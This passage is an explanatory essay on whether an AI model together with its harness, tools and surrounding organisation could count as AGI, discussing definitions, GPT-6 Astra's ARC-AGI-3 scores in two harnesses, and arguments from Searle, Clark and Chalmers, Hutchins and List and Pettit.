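# Whether a model and its surrounding organisation could count as AGI, and what separates a model from an autonomous agent

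## What counts as a model, an agent, a system and AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an artificial system that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks, unlike a program that can only play chess or predict the shapes of proteins. Definitions differ, and public argument mostly concerns whether a single model has reached AGI. But few people now use a model on its own. Companies run models inside software that keeps notes for them, connects them to a web browser and passes their work to other models, and people check the results. Could such a whole have general intelligence when no single part does? And what does a model alone lack that an autonomous agent needs? The main candidates are the ability to tell its own actions from outside input and the ability to learn lastingly from experience.

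### One request in three settings

A model is a trained neural network that turns an input into an output. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and in ordinary use they then stay fixed. If someone types "Book me a train to Edinburgh for Friday morning" into a bare language model, it returns only text. That text may include sensible advice about stations and fares, or even a booking confirmation, but no ticket is booked because the model isn't connected to a railway's sales system. It cannot look up Friday's timetable either. The request affects the reply only while it is in the context window, the limited stretch of text the model can take into account at one time. A new conversation the next day starts from the same weights and doesn't include the earlier request.

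The same weights can also run in a harness, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, controls what it remembers and feeds its outputs back to it. The exchange then becomes a loop. The model outputs a command to open the railway's website, and the harness carries it out and returns the page as new input. The model then outputs a choice of train, and the harness clicks on it. When the site has a question about discount cards, the harness fetches notes from earlier conversations, which include the traveller's card number. If the history outgrows the context window, the harness can replace it with a summary so that work can continue, which is called compaction. A model running in a harness and acting over many steps towards a goal is an agent. This agent gets the traveller a ticket, whereas the same model without a harness could only talk about tickets.

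The harness can greatly affect how well a model performs. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes running one of the company's models on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, first in the benchmark's official harness and then in one that kept the model's earlier reasoning and compacted long histories. In the second harness, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness.

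Work also moves the other way, from the harness into the model. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called the past two years a "connector era", in which developers had to write a special link to each piece of software before an AI could use it. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, can work through the screen instead. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, describes it as operating browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a launch video in which it booked a tennis court. Brockman added that some of the instruction files OpenAI's staff had painstakingly written to show models how the company works now make Astra's results worse. He compared such scaffolding to training wheels. Since the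 model may soon do work that the harness does now, the line between them is a poor basis for a permanent definition.

The third setting is a travel office. One agent watches fares, another checks the traveller's calendar, a third pays, and a human supervisor approves the purchases and sends back the bad ones. For any one model in the office, the surrounding organisation is the other agents, the supervisor, the spending rules and the stored records. The system is everything that one counts as producing the ticket. The office divides the work and checks for errors, but this makes it harder to tell which part deserves credit for a result. Suppose it handles 1,000 bookings and every traveller arrives on time, but the supervisor had to catch 40 bookings for the wrong train. The office as a whole got all 1,000 bookings right, while the agents got 960 right before the supervisor's corrections.

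### What each definition is a definition of

Definitions of AGI differ in the same way, though their wording often hides it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The plural "systems" can cover harnesses, tools and teams of models. "Highly autonomous" narrows this, since needing a supervisor to approve every payment counts against a system's autonomy. If the system includes people, the definition compares people with AI to people without it, and a win for the mixed team is little evidence of what the AI can do alone.

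OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI more loosely than the company's charter, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a phrase that doesn't mention autonomy or work. A model that answers every question brilliantly but never acts could meet this definition and fail the charter's.

According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), ARC Prize, the foundation behind the puzzle games above, has the stated aim of measuring progress towards systems that acquire new skills efficiently. That depends on how a system changes with experience, so a huge store of existing skill does not help much by itself. The aim does not specify where the learning has to happen. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, and even the lower-scoring harness let the model carry forward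 notes of its own choosing.

The Google DeepMind researchers' framework of levels, as AGI Society summarises it, separates the breadth of a system's capabilities from how well it performs. This is useful because people often conflate the two in everyday talk. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google compares the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. Anyone who cares only about breadth can conclude that AGI has already arrived. Sloan (2026) does so in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, dating AGI to OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, a model that outdid specialised models across a wide range of language tasks. On that reading, a bare model qualifies as AGI regardless of the organisation around it. The position is consistent, but it makes AGI much less than what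 most people were waiting for, as Sloan more or less admits in granting that the big models still fail at many tasks.

A newer Google DeepMind paper, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), takes AGI to be human-level and describes artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system "more intelligent and cognitively capable than large organizations of humans". One of its four routes to ASI runs through large collectives of agents, so a collective can count as ASI. That route starts from AGI, however, whereas in the proposal known as patchwork AGI, coordinated agents produce general ability although none of them is general alone.

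*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and makes this specific using a theory of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. Ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory, vision and speed, count for ten percentage points each, and a score of 100% means AGI. GPT-5 scored 57%. Long-term memory storage is one of the ten, so an AI that stores no lasting memories can score at most 90%.

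It is unclear whether an agent with a good notes file could earn those ten points. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test underlying abilities rather than tasks that a system might solve through "compensatory strategies", and using a notes file in place of memory seems to be such a strategy. But the tasks test behaviour, such as recalling the gist of a story or applying a user's corrections consistently and unprompted over time, and an agent might do both by looking things up. The definition does exclude an organisation's pooled expertise. It covers the abilities of one educated person, and the paper expressly sets aside both the combined knowledge of all such people and specialised economic know-how.

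Brockman takes the opposite view of memory in the Stratechery interview. He cares whether the system as a whole can learn from its user and adapt, and considers it a detail whether memory sits in the weights or in a scratchpad. Joscha Bach, whom Musser describes as a pioneer of AGI research, would probably not accept this. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason better. His standard applies to the learner itself, so a bulky model would not meet it regardless of the equipment around it.

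| Definition | The property it picks out | Can a whole system qualify? | Autonomy or learning required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, charter | Performance at paid work | Yes, if people do little of the steering | Autonomy |
| OpenAI, looser wording | Being smarter than humans in general | Yes | Neither |
| ARC Prize | Efficiency in acquiring skills | Yes, and the harness changes the score | Learning |
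| Google DeepMind, levels | Breadth and level of performance | Yes | Neither is a scale of its own |
| Genewein and colleagues, on ASI | Outdoing large human organisations | Yes, including collectives of agents | Neither, in the short description |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | The profile of one educated adult | Arguable for a model with notes, no for a pool of experts | Learning, as lasting storage |

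### Why the question became practical

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and under their agreement its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once AGI arrived, so for several years a good deal of money depended on what counted as AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the two companies dealt with a trigger that nobody could measure. The definition in OpenAI's charter was no help in a contract. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported on documents that defined AGI as the point when OpenAI had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This is a strange definition of intelligence, because profit depends on customers, prices, sales staff and data centres as well as on model weights, so the test measured something close to the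 whole firm.

Before October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, and Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft feared a premature declaration. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any such declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and cover models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified that OpenAI had reached AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. The two companies would share revenue until the panel verified AGI. To assess a declaration, the panel would need to know whether it was judging a set of weights or a product with a browser, a memory and a supporting staff.

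No panel ever had to answer the question in public. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) published new terms based on dates. Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032, though it is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The statement does not mention AGI, and Willison inferred from that phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied. Brockman later confirmed this at the Astra press briefing, according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He said that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

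By September 2026, OpenAI could use the term AGI without triggering its old contract. Brockman ended the briefing on 3 September with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), he thought the company had reached AGI but left readers to decide. In the Stratechery interview, recorded before the launch, he could not say which of the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote without hedging that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and had sold it the chips, and Fortune (2026) reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus immediately raised Huang's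 financial incentive. The incentive does not make Huang wrong. More relevant here, TechSpot (2026) reports that this was his second declaration of the year, and that in the first he had cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw rather than a new model.

Neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, a test or a threshold, as AGI Society noted a week after the launch. Journalists applied different definitions. Franzen measured Brockman's remark against the charter's definition, while The Next Web used "generally smarter than humans". AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's Imitation Game, in which a machine has to converse like a person. These include tests of employment and robotics, as well as ten tasks from Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would take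 success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. AGI Society concluded that none of the tests is generally accepted. Its table had to use evidence from earlier GPT models for the Imitation Game, so the comparison, though careful, does not cover Astra alone. The AI researcher Toby Walsh went further in Information Age, suggesting that the word "general" probably means there can never be a single test.

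### Boundary, people and unity

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating three questions, one of which is where the boundary of the system lies. AGI Society gives an example. Within days of the declarations, OpenAI announced a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model stronger than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra had then formalised and verified it. The system did historic mathematics if it includes both models, but only checked the proof if it is Astra alone. Drawing a wide boundary is legitimate, but widening it soon makes general ability trivial to achieve. A whole national economy would have general ability with or without any AI in it.

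It therefore also matters how much of the ability comes from people. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer of the field, told Musser that Astra only did faster what he could have done on his own. If so, some of the range Astra shows when working with Goertzel is his. The travel office has the same problem with its forty corrections, where the remedy is fairly simple in principle. One could remove the supervisor and count again, or keep the supervisor and use a weaker model.

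The remaining question is whether the whole acts as one agent. Breadth alone doesn't make it one. A market for rail tickets takes in more information than any trader has, but we don't normally think of the market as having aims. Philosophers use the term group agent for a group organised so that it has beliefs and aims of its own and acts on them. The travel office might or might not be one. If the agent that watches fares and the agent that pays work from different prices, and nothing in the office reconciles them, it is hard to say what the office believes the ticket costs. This would only be a defect under the looser definitions of AGI, but it is more serious under the charter's, because a "highly autonomous" system has to be something that acts.

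Acting as one thing over time takes capacities that a lone model may not have. One is self-monitoring, which means tracking what one has done and thought as distinct from what came from outside. Suppose the agent that pays finds the words "payment approved" in its context window. It may have written them itself after the supervisor agreed, or they may have come from a web page. The model receives both as text, so the agent needs self-monitoring to tell them apart. Another capacity is continual learning, which means a lasting gain in knowledge or skill from new experience after training, without losing earlier skills. Suppose the agent discovers on Friday that reloading the railway's payment page charges the card twice. The model's weights are the same on Monday, so the agent can use the discovery only if it was saved in the notes and the harness retrieves the right note at the right moment.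 Brockman would accept that as learning so long as the system adapts.

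## One model with two scores: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much an agent's performance can depend on what its harness retains. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested the same weights on the same games in two harnesses, which differed in how much of the model's own history they returned to it on each turn. At the highest reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% in one and 98.6% in the other. The better harness may have added an ability the model lacked, or the poorer one may have kept the model from using an ability it already had.

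### The games and the scoring

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games designed to be unlike any existing game. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The player gets no instructions and has to work out even what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar pictures, so the games rely only on basic notions such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Each game's first level is easy and shows how the controls work, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced.

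The score compares the number of actions an AI needs with the number needed by people who are also seeing the game for the first time. Only moves in the game count as actions, however much the AI thinks between them. If the human baseline for a level (roughly the median among testers who finished it) is h actions and the AI takes a, the AI scores (h/a)² on that level. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, an AI that matches the baseline on the first four and never solves the last gets (1+2+3+4)/15, or about 67%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, which can make up for slow play elsewhere in the game but not for an unfinished level.

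ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. But OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average tester scored about 48% on the public games. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%.

### What the model gets back each turn

In the standard harness, each turn begins with the current frame as text, a record of earlier moves and a short prompt telling the model to win. The model reasons privately, then writes a reply that ends in an action. The harness plays the action and carries the reply into the next turn, but discards the reasoning. If the model works out that clicking a blue bar rotates the maze but replies only with the click, the next turn's input will include the click but not the reason for it.

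OpenAI examined the official harness in July and found that the model was also losing the record of its moves, because the harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so about forty frames would fill that space even at one character per cell, and a single move can produce several frames of animation. In a long game, the model would soon have no record of the opening moves.

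The provider adapter keeps the model's private reasoning and returns it with the next frame. ARC Prize can't read this reasoning, but with OpenAI's models the harness only has to pass along the ID of the previous response. When the history grows too long, the adapter compacts it instead of dropping the oldest part. Neither feature contains information about the games. ARC Prize's testing policy also leaves code execution and web search off unless it declares otherwise, so the adapter's advantage shouldn't come from extra tools.

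### Astra's scores in September

ARC Prize published results for six settings of reasoning effort. All of them are on the semi-private games, a set of 55 that it keeps off the internet and uses to test commercial models.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness (rounded) | Cost, provider adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
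| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The usual headline comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, uses the best score from each column, but those scores come from different effort levels. The gap is 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. The difference between 98.6% and 99.9% within the adapter column probably means little, because ARC Prize runs each test only once.

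The adapter was cheaper at every setting. On the games Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times faster. Even so, the 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

Astra's 62.7% seems to reflect unfinished games more than inefficient play. Because the scoring squares the ratio of actions, a player could also score 62.7% by finishing every level with about a quarter more moves than people need. But ARC Prize observed that once a leading model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. The number of games solved in both harnesses also suggests outright failures. Astra did this 167 times, counting each game once per effort setting and including the 25 public games. If ARC Prize ran all 80 games at all six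 settings, that is 167 out of 480. Since Astra solved nearly everything with the adapter, it must then have left most games unfinished without it.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and no reasoning, 34 points above its score at maximum reasoning in the standard harness, and concluded that the scaffolding had outperformed the reasoning setting. The 96.7% figure is correct, but the conclusion is less secure. In the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning (35.2%) as with low reasoning (17.5%), which would be very odd if the "none" setting really meant that the model didn't think.

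ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but a likely reason is that a model without private reasoning does its working in the visible reply, which the standard harness carries forward in full. The runs with no reasoning were also the most expensive in both columns, which is consistent with long replies. If so, Astra was still thinking in the 96.7% run, but in its visible replies. The adapter would then have had little private reasoning to preserve, and much of the jump from 35.2% to 96.7% would have come from better handling of the long history.

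### OpenAI's experiment on GPT-5.6 Sol

The adapter grew out of a dispute over an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026. Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's researchers read through Sol's attempts and saw that it dwelt on each move without making progress. They rebuilt the harness with retained reasoning and compaction, two settings that OpenAI already used in its own products. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used a sixth of the output tokens.

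The drop in token use helps explain the low score. When its reasoning was discarded after every action, Sol had to interpret the game afresh each time, which took a lot of text and often made it lose track of its plan. The cut-off then removed the early moves from which it might have reconstructed the rules. A model in this position can reason well on each turn and still learn very little over a hundred turns. Once Sol could see its earlier thinking, it put less effort into each move and kept to coherent strategies for longer. OpenAI reports only the joint effect of the two settings, so its experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

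In July, OpenAI tested its own model in its own harness on games anyone can download, and it had an obvious interest in a better score. ARC Prize's September runs make that result much easier to believe, because they found the same pattern with a different model on hidden games.

The like-for-like starting point for Sol's 38.3% is 13.3%, which makes the improvement threefold. Comparing 38.3% with Sol's 7.8% would wrongly suggest a fivefold improvement. Adjusting scores between the two sets of games isn't straightforward. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper of April describes the public games as materially easier than the private ones, which fits Sol's scores. ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones, and accepts differences of up to 15 points between the two as good agreement.

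News outlets made such comparisons anyway. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, although Opus 5's score came from ARC Prize's official testing and Sol's from OpenAI's harness on the public games. After Astra's launch, many outlets compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Constantin, whose own publication had done so, noted that the two scores came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large gain for two months.

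### Which harnesses should count

OpenAI concluded that benchmarks rarely measure a model alone, because scores also depend on how testers set up the test. It recommended testing models with the settings that its products use. ARC Prize had wanted one plain setup for every company's models, so that differences in scores would reflect differences between the models.

ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of harnesses. Before launch, it hired researchers to build some around three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. Its builders had evidently included a strategy that suited some games and not others. To show that a harness can produce a high score that isn't the model's own, ARC Prize also released a "harness" that scores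 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves.

According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark and co-founded ARC Prize, replied to OpenAI that harnesses made to solve the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, are not allowed. He said general-purpose settings are allowed if the provider didn't develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to all its customers. Chollet conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost. The Decoder took the reply as an admission that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. By September, ARC Prize was publishing results from both harnesses, labelled as answers to different questions.

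I think Chollet's rule is sensible for a leaderboard, because it stops people from adding their own understanding of the games to the score. But it sorts harnesses by where they came from, and a general-purpose feature can still account for a large part of the score, so passing the rule doesn't show that the ability belongs to the model.

### Added ability or hidden ability

If the adapter supplied the ability, a weaker model should gain nearly as much from it, but Sol reached only 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, whereas Astra never fell below 96.7% with the adapter. The games and software differed, but the gap of 58 points is far larger than the 15 that ARC Prize tolerates between its sets. Unlike the Duke harness, the adapter also helped across dozens of unseen games, as expected of software that contains no knowledge of any particular game. Constantin's headline therefore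 goes too far in saying that the score came from a harness and not the model.

The opposite claim, that the ability was in the model all along, also needs qualifying. Because Astra's weights stay fixed, anything it discovers on move 30 reaches move 31 only as text. The weights contain the ability to work out rules and to make good use of a record of them. The standard harness hid much of this ability by damaging the record, but the ability could not have produced a high score without some record. The 62.7% score doesn't measure the model alone either, because the standard harness also stores notes and returns them.

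The adapter gives the fairer comparison with people, because ARC Prize's testers remembered their own reasoning from one move to the next. Erasing it after every click would not be a fair test of human intelligence. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where the model itself has to decide what is worth writing down. This is a reasonable demand, since people with important work to do also have to keep good notes. Astra kept rather good notes, using a compact shorthand it invented for the positions of objects, the rules it had found and the moves it planned. This shorthand must account for some of its lead over Sol in the same harness.

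The case that a harness adds ability is much stronger for harnesses that people build for the games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry built on an open model that ran for nine hours on a single graphics card, without internet access. Its agents tested guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves, and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files that remained available beyond the context window. The best version scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. The system's designers supplied a good part of the method, such as writing down which guesses had failed. It is still hard to tell how much of the result came from the harness, because one of the submitted versions also used weights with further training, and Frieder attributes the result to many choices together.

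ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. Because a computer ran the searches and the human testers had no such help, ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

The results ARC Prize released on 4 December 2026 show that other models have the gap too. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor released in November, scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% in the standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best standard score, 81.2%, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists it at 97.72%, presumably with the adapter. Fable and Argon therefore score almost the same when the provider's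 software manages their past reasoning, but are 31 points apart when they rely on their own notes.

This makes it hard to dismiss the standard harness as merely a bad test. It tests a skill that the adapter makes largely unnecessary, which is choosing what to keep from one's own thinking in order to carry on later. An agent without a well-designed memory needs that skill, but one with the adapter may not, as long as someone else maintains the adapter. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper predicted in April that the best general ideas would move from outside harnesses into the companies' own software and finally into models, as had happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3. If memory management goes the same way, a later model may get the higher score with no adapter, and the ability that now seems to belong to the system will count as the model's own.

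## Companies, notebooks and the Chinese room: older arguments about whole systems

If a later model takes over the memory work that a harness does now, the same work will be done in a different place. Long before harnesses existed, philosophers argued about whether such a move matters. John Searle used it to deny that a whole system could understand what the person inside it did not. Andy Clark and David Chalmers used the same kind of move to argue that a notebook can be part of someone's mind. Work on courts and companies deals with systems made up of people. If the boundary of an AGI is drawn generously, this work raises the awkward possibility that large companies qualified long ago.

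### The man who memorised the room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, disputed some researchers' claim that a program from Yale literally understood the short stories it answered questions about. In a typical story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. A reader can infer that he didn't eat it, and the program could also answer questions of this sort.

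Searle tested this by imagining himself doing the program's job. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English that tell him which symbols to hand back, based only on their shapes. He doesn't know that the batches are background knowledge, a story and some questions, or that the symbols he returns are answers. With much practice, he gets so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the program has nothing he lacks, so Searle concluded that it doesn't understand the stories either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, by 1991 the computer scientist Pat Hayes had defined cognitive science as the ongoing project of refuting Searle's argument.

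The systems reply, which Searle had heard at Berkeley, is that the whole system understands Chinese, and the man is only one part of it. The system also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of Chinese symbols. Searle answered that the man could memorise all of it and do the work in his head, outdoors. Everything in the system would then be in him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

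This is a good answer to anyone who thought that the paper made the difference. But it assumes that if the man doesn't understand, nothing inside him does, and that isn't a safe assumption in general. A company may not know that a bridge is cracked even though one of its inspectors does. Some defenders of the systems reply said that the man now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replied that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. That fairly describes what the man knows about the rules, but Searle's opponents had already granted that the man knows no Chinese, so it doesn't settle what the subsystem knows.

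Searle's argument is stronger when he asks what reason there is to believe that the second subsystem exists. The only evidence is that the answers come out right, and the two sides disagree about whether right answers are enough. He also argued, less convincingly, that the systems reply would imply that stomachs understand things, since a stomach processes information too at some level of description. Native speakers can ask the room a new question and get a sensible answer, but nobody has found a way to interpret digestion as doing the same.

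Searle grants at the start that the room's answers are perfect, and this is the most important feature of his argument for AGI, because the argument is about understanding while most definitions of AGI are about performance. Judged by performance, the room is a clear case of a whole with an ability that no part has, since neither the man nor the rulebook could answer a question in Chinese alone. Someone who thinks general intelligence requires real understanding can still use Searle's argument against a model in a harness, including one with tools. He considered a robot whose computer receives symbols from a camera and sends out symbols that move its legs. He argued that if the man took the computer's place, he would manipulate those symbols without knowing that he was seeing or walking.

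### Otto's notebook

Searle moved the rulebook into the man's head to show that the location of the parts made no difference. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, agree about location but are far more generous about what counts as thinking. They argue that if we would readily call a process thinking when it happens in the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside, which philosophers call the parity principle. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. Turning it by 90 degrees this way takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, compared with about 1,000 in the imagination.

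They then apply it to belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook, which he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address, and goes there too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her.

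Only some useful objects qualify. Otto's notebook does because he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant, can easily get at the information in it, and trusts what he finds without checking. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether belief requires this. They expect that, for most people, the internet would not meet several of these conditions.

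By these standards, the case for counting the adapter that raised Astra's score as part of the agent is fairly good, because what it keeps is available on every turn without a search. The case is much weaker for a web page that the agent opens once. But Otto could already think before he bought the notebook, so his example supports counting a capable model and its notes as one system, and gives little support to the idea that intelligence can come from parts that have none. The same limit applies to Clark and Chalmers's suggestion that a spouse, or a waiter who remembers one's favourite meals, might hold some of one's beliefs, since these people already have minds.

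In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa object that interacting closely with a thinker doesn't make something part of the thinking. They illustrate the mistake with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Similarly, the nerve cells that make a muscle contract are coupled to the muscle but aren't part of it. To distinguish the causes of thinking from its parts, they say, one needs a "mark of the cognitive", a theory of what makes a process cognitive. Theirs requires states whose meaning doesn't depend on convention. The ink in Otto's notebook means 53rd Street only because people have agreed on how to write addresses, whereas nobody had to agree on what the states of Inga's brain would mean.

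In a reply printed after Adams and Aizawa's chapter, Clark points out that a single nerve cell in a monkey's visual cortex doesn't think, yet it is part of a monkey that does. He and Chalmers never meant that the notebook thinks, only that it belongs to a system that does. This answers the joke but not the worry behind it. Clark and Chalmers note that Otto would do worse without the notebook, as he would without part of his brain. But he would also do worse without his glasses, so this shows only that the notebook matters. The argument that it is part of his mind has to rest on the conditions about constant use, access and trust.

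The proposed mark of the cognitive doesn't help much with AI. If thinking requires meaning that doesn't come from convention, it is an open question whether a model trained on human text has any, with or without its notes. The test might well exclude both the model and the harness, which wouldn't settle where to draw a line between them. Zed Adams (not Fred Adams, who co-wrote the pencil joke) and Maher offer a more usable test in *Cognitive Spread*. They deny that the main argument for extended minds commits the fallacy, but hold that thinking spreads across a system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for what it means. In the travel office from the first section, the paying agent might rely on an out-of-date fare. If some part of the office treats this as the office's own mistake and corrects it, the case for one extended thinker is better than if each agent merely passes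 its text along.

### Finding a ship's position

A working team is a more realistic example than a man who has memorised a rulebook. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) studied navigation on the bridge of a US Navy ship. Near land, a team of about five has to fix the ship's position every few minutes. Some take sightings of known landmarks, and others draw the sightings as lines on a chart, which cross where the ship is. Hutchins had gone aboard to study how individuals think in their normal surroundings, but after his first period at sea he decided instead to study the team together with its instruments and charts.

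He describes the team's work as a computation in which information passes from one medium to another: from a view of a landmark to a number, then to a spoken report, then to a pencil line. He can describe this without saying what goes on in anyone's head. He argues that a group's cognitive abilities depend on its organisation, and that knowing its members is not enough to predict them. A group can do better or worse than an individual, and when Hutchins simulated communities of simple neural networks, he found that more communication was not always better.

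This is good evidence that a group can do cognitive work as a unit, but it doesn't show that general intelligence can arise from narrow parts. The sailors could all hold a conversation, cook a meal or learn a new trade, but their team did one job. Organising them had made a narrow system out of general intelligences, which is the reverse of what patchwork AGI needs. In *The gathering swarm*, a post on a Bank of England staff blog, Gharbawi cites Hutchins to support the idea that AGI could emerge from many agents, but accepts that today's distributed systems lack the agency and intentionality AGI would need.

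### Three judges and one contract

The navigation team also doesn't need opinions of its own, because the Navy decides where the ship is going and the team works out where it is. A court or a company does need them, because it has to take positions and answer for them later. List and Pettit (2002) show in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that this is harder than it sounds, starting from an example that legal scholars had already discussed.

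Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour would breach a contract of that kind. The judges vote as follows.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

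Each judge is consistent, but the majority is not, since it accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the court votes only on the conclusion, it finds the defendant not liable. If it votes on the premises and draws the conclusion itself, it finds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges disagree.

One might hope that a cleverer voting rule would avoid this. List and Pettit prove that none can, given some modest requirements. The group's judgments must be complete (for every proposition at issue, it accepts either the proposition or its negation), consistent, and closed under deduction (it accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). The rule that produces them must also meet three conditions:

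- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of views that members might hold, provided each member's own views are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
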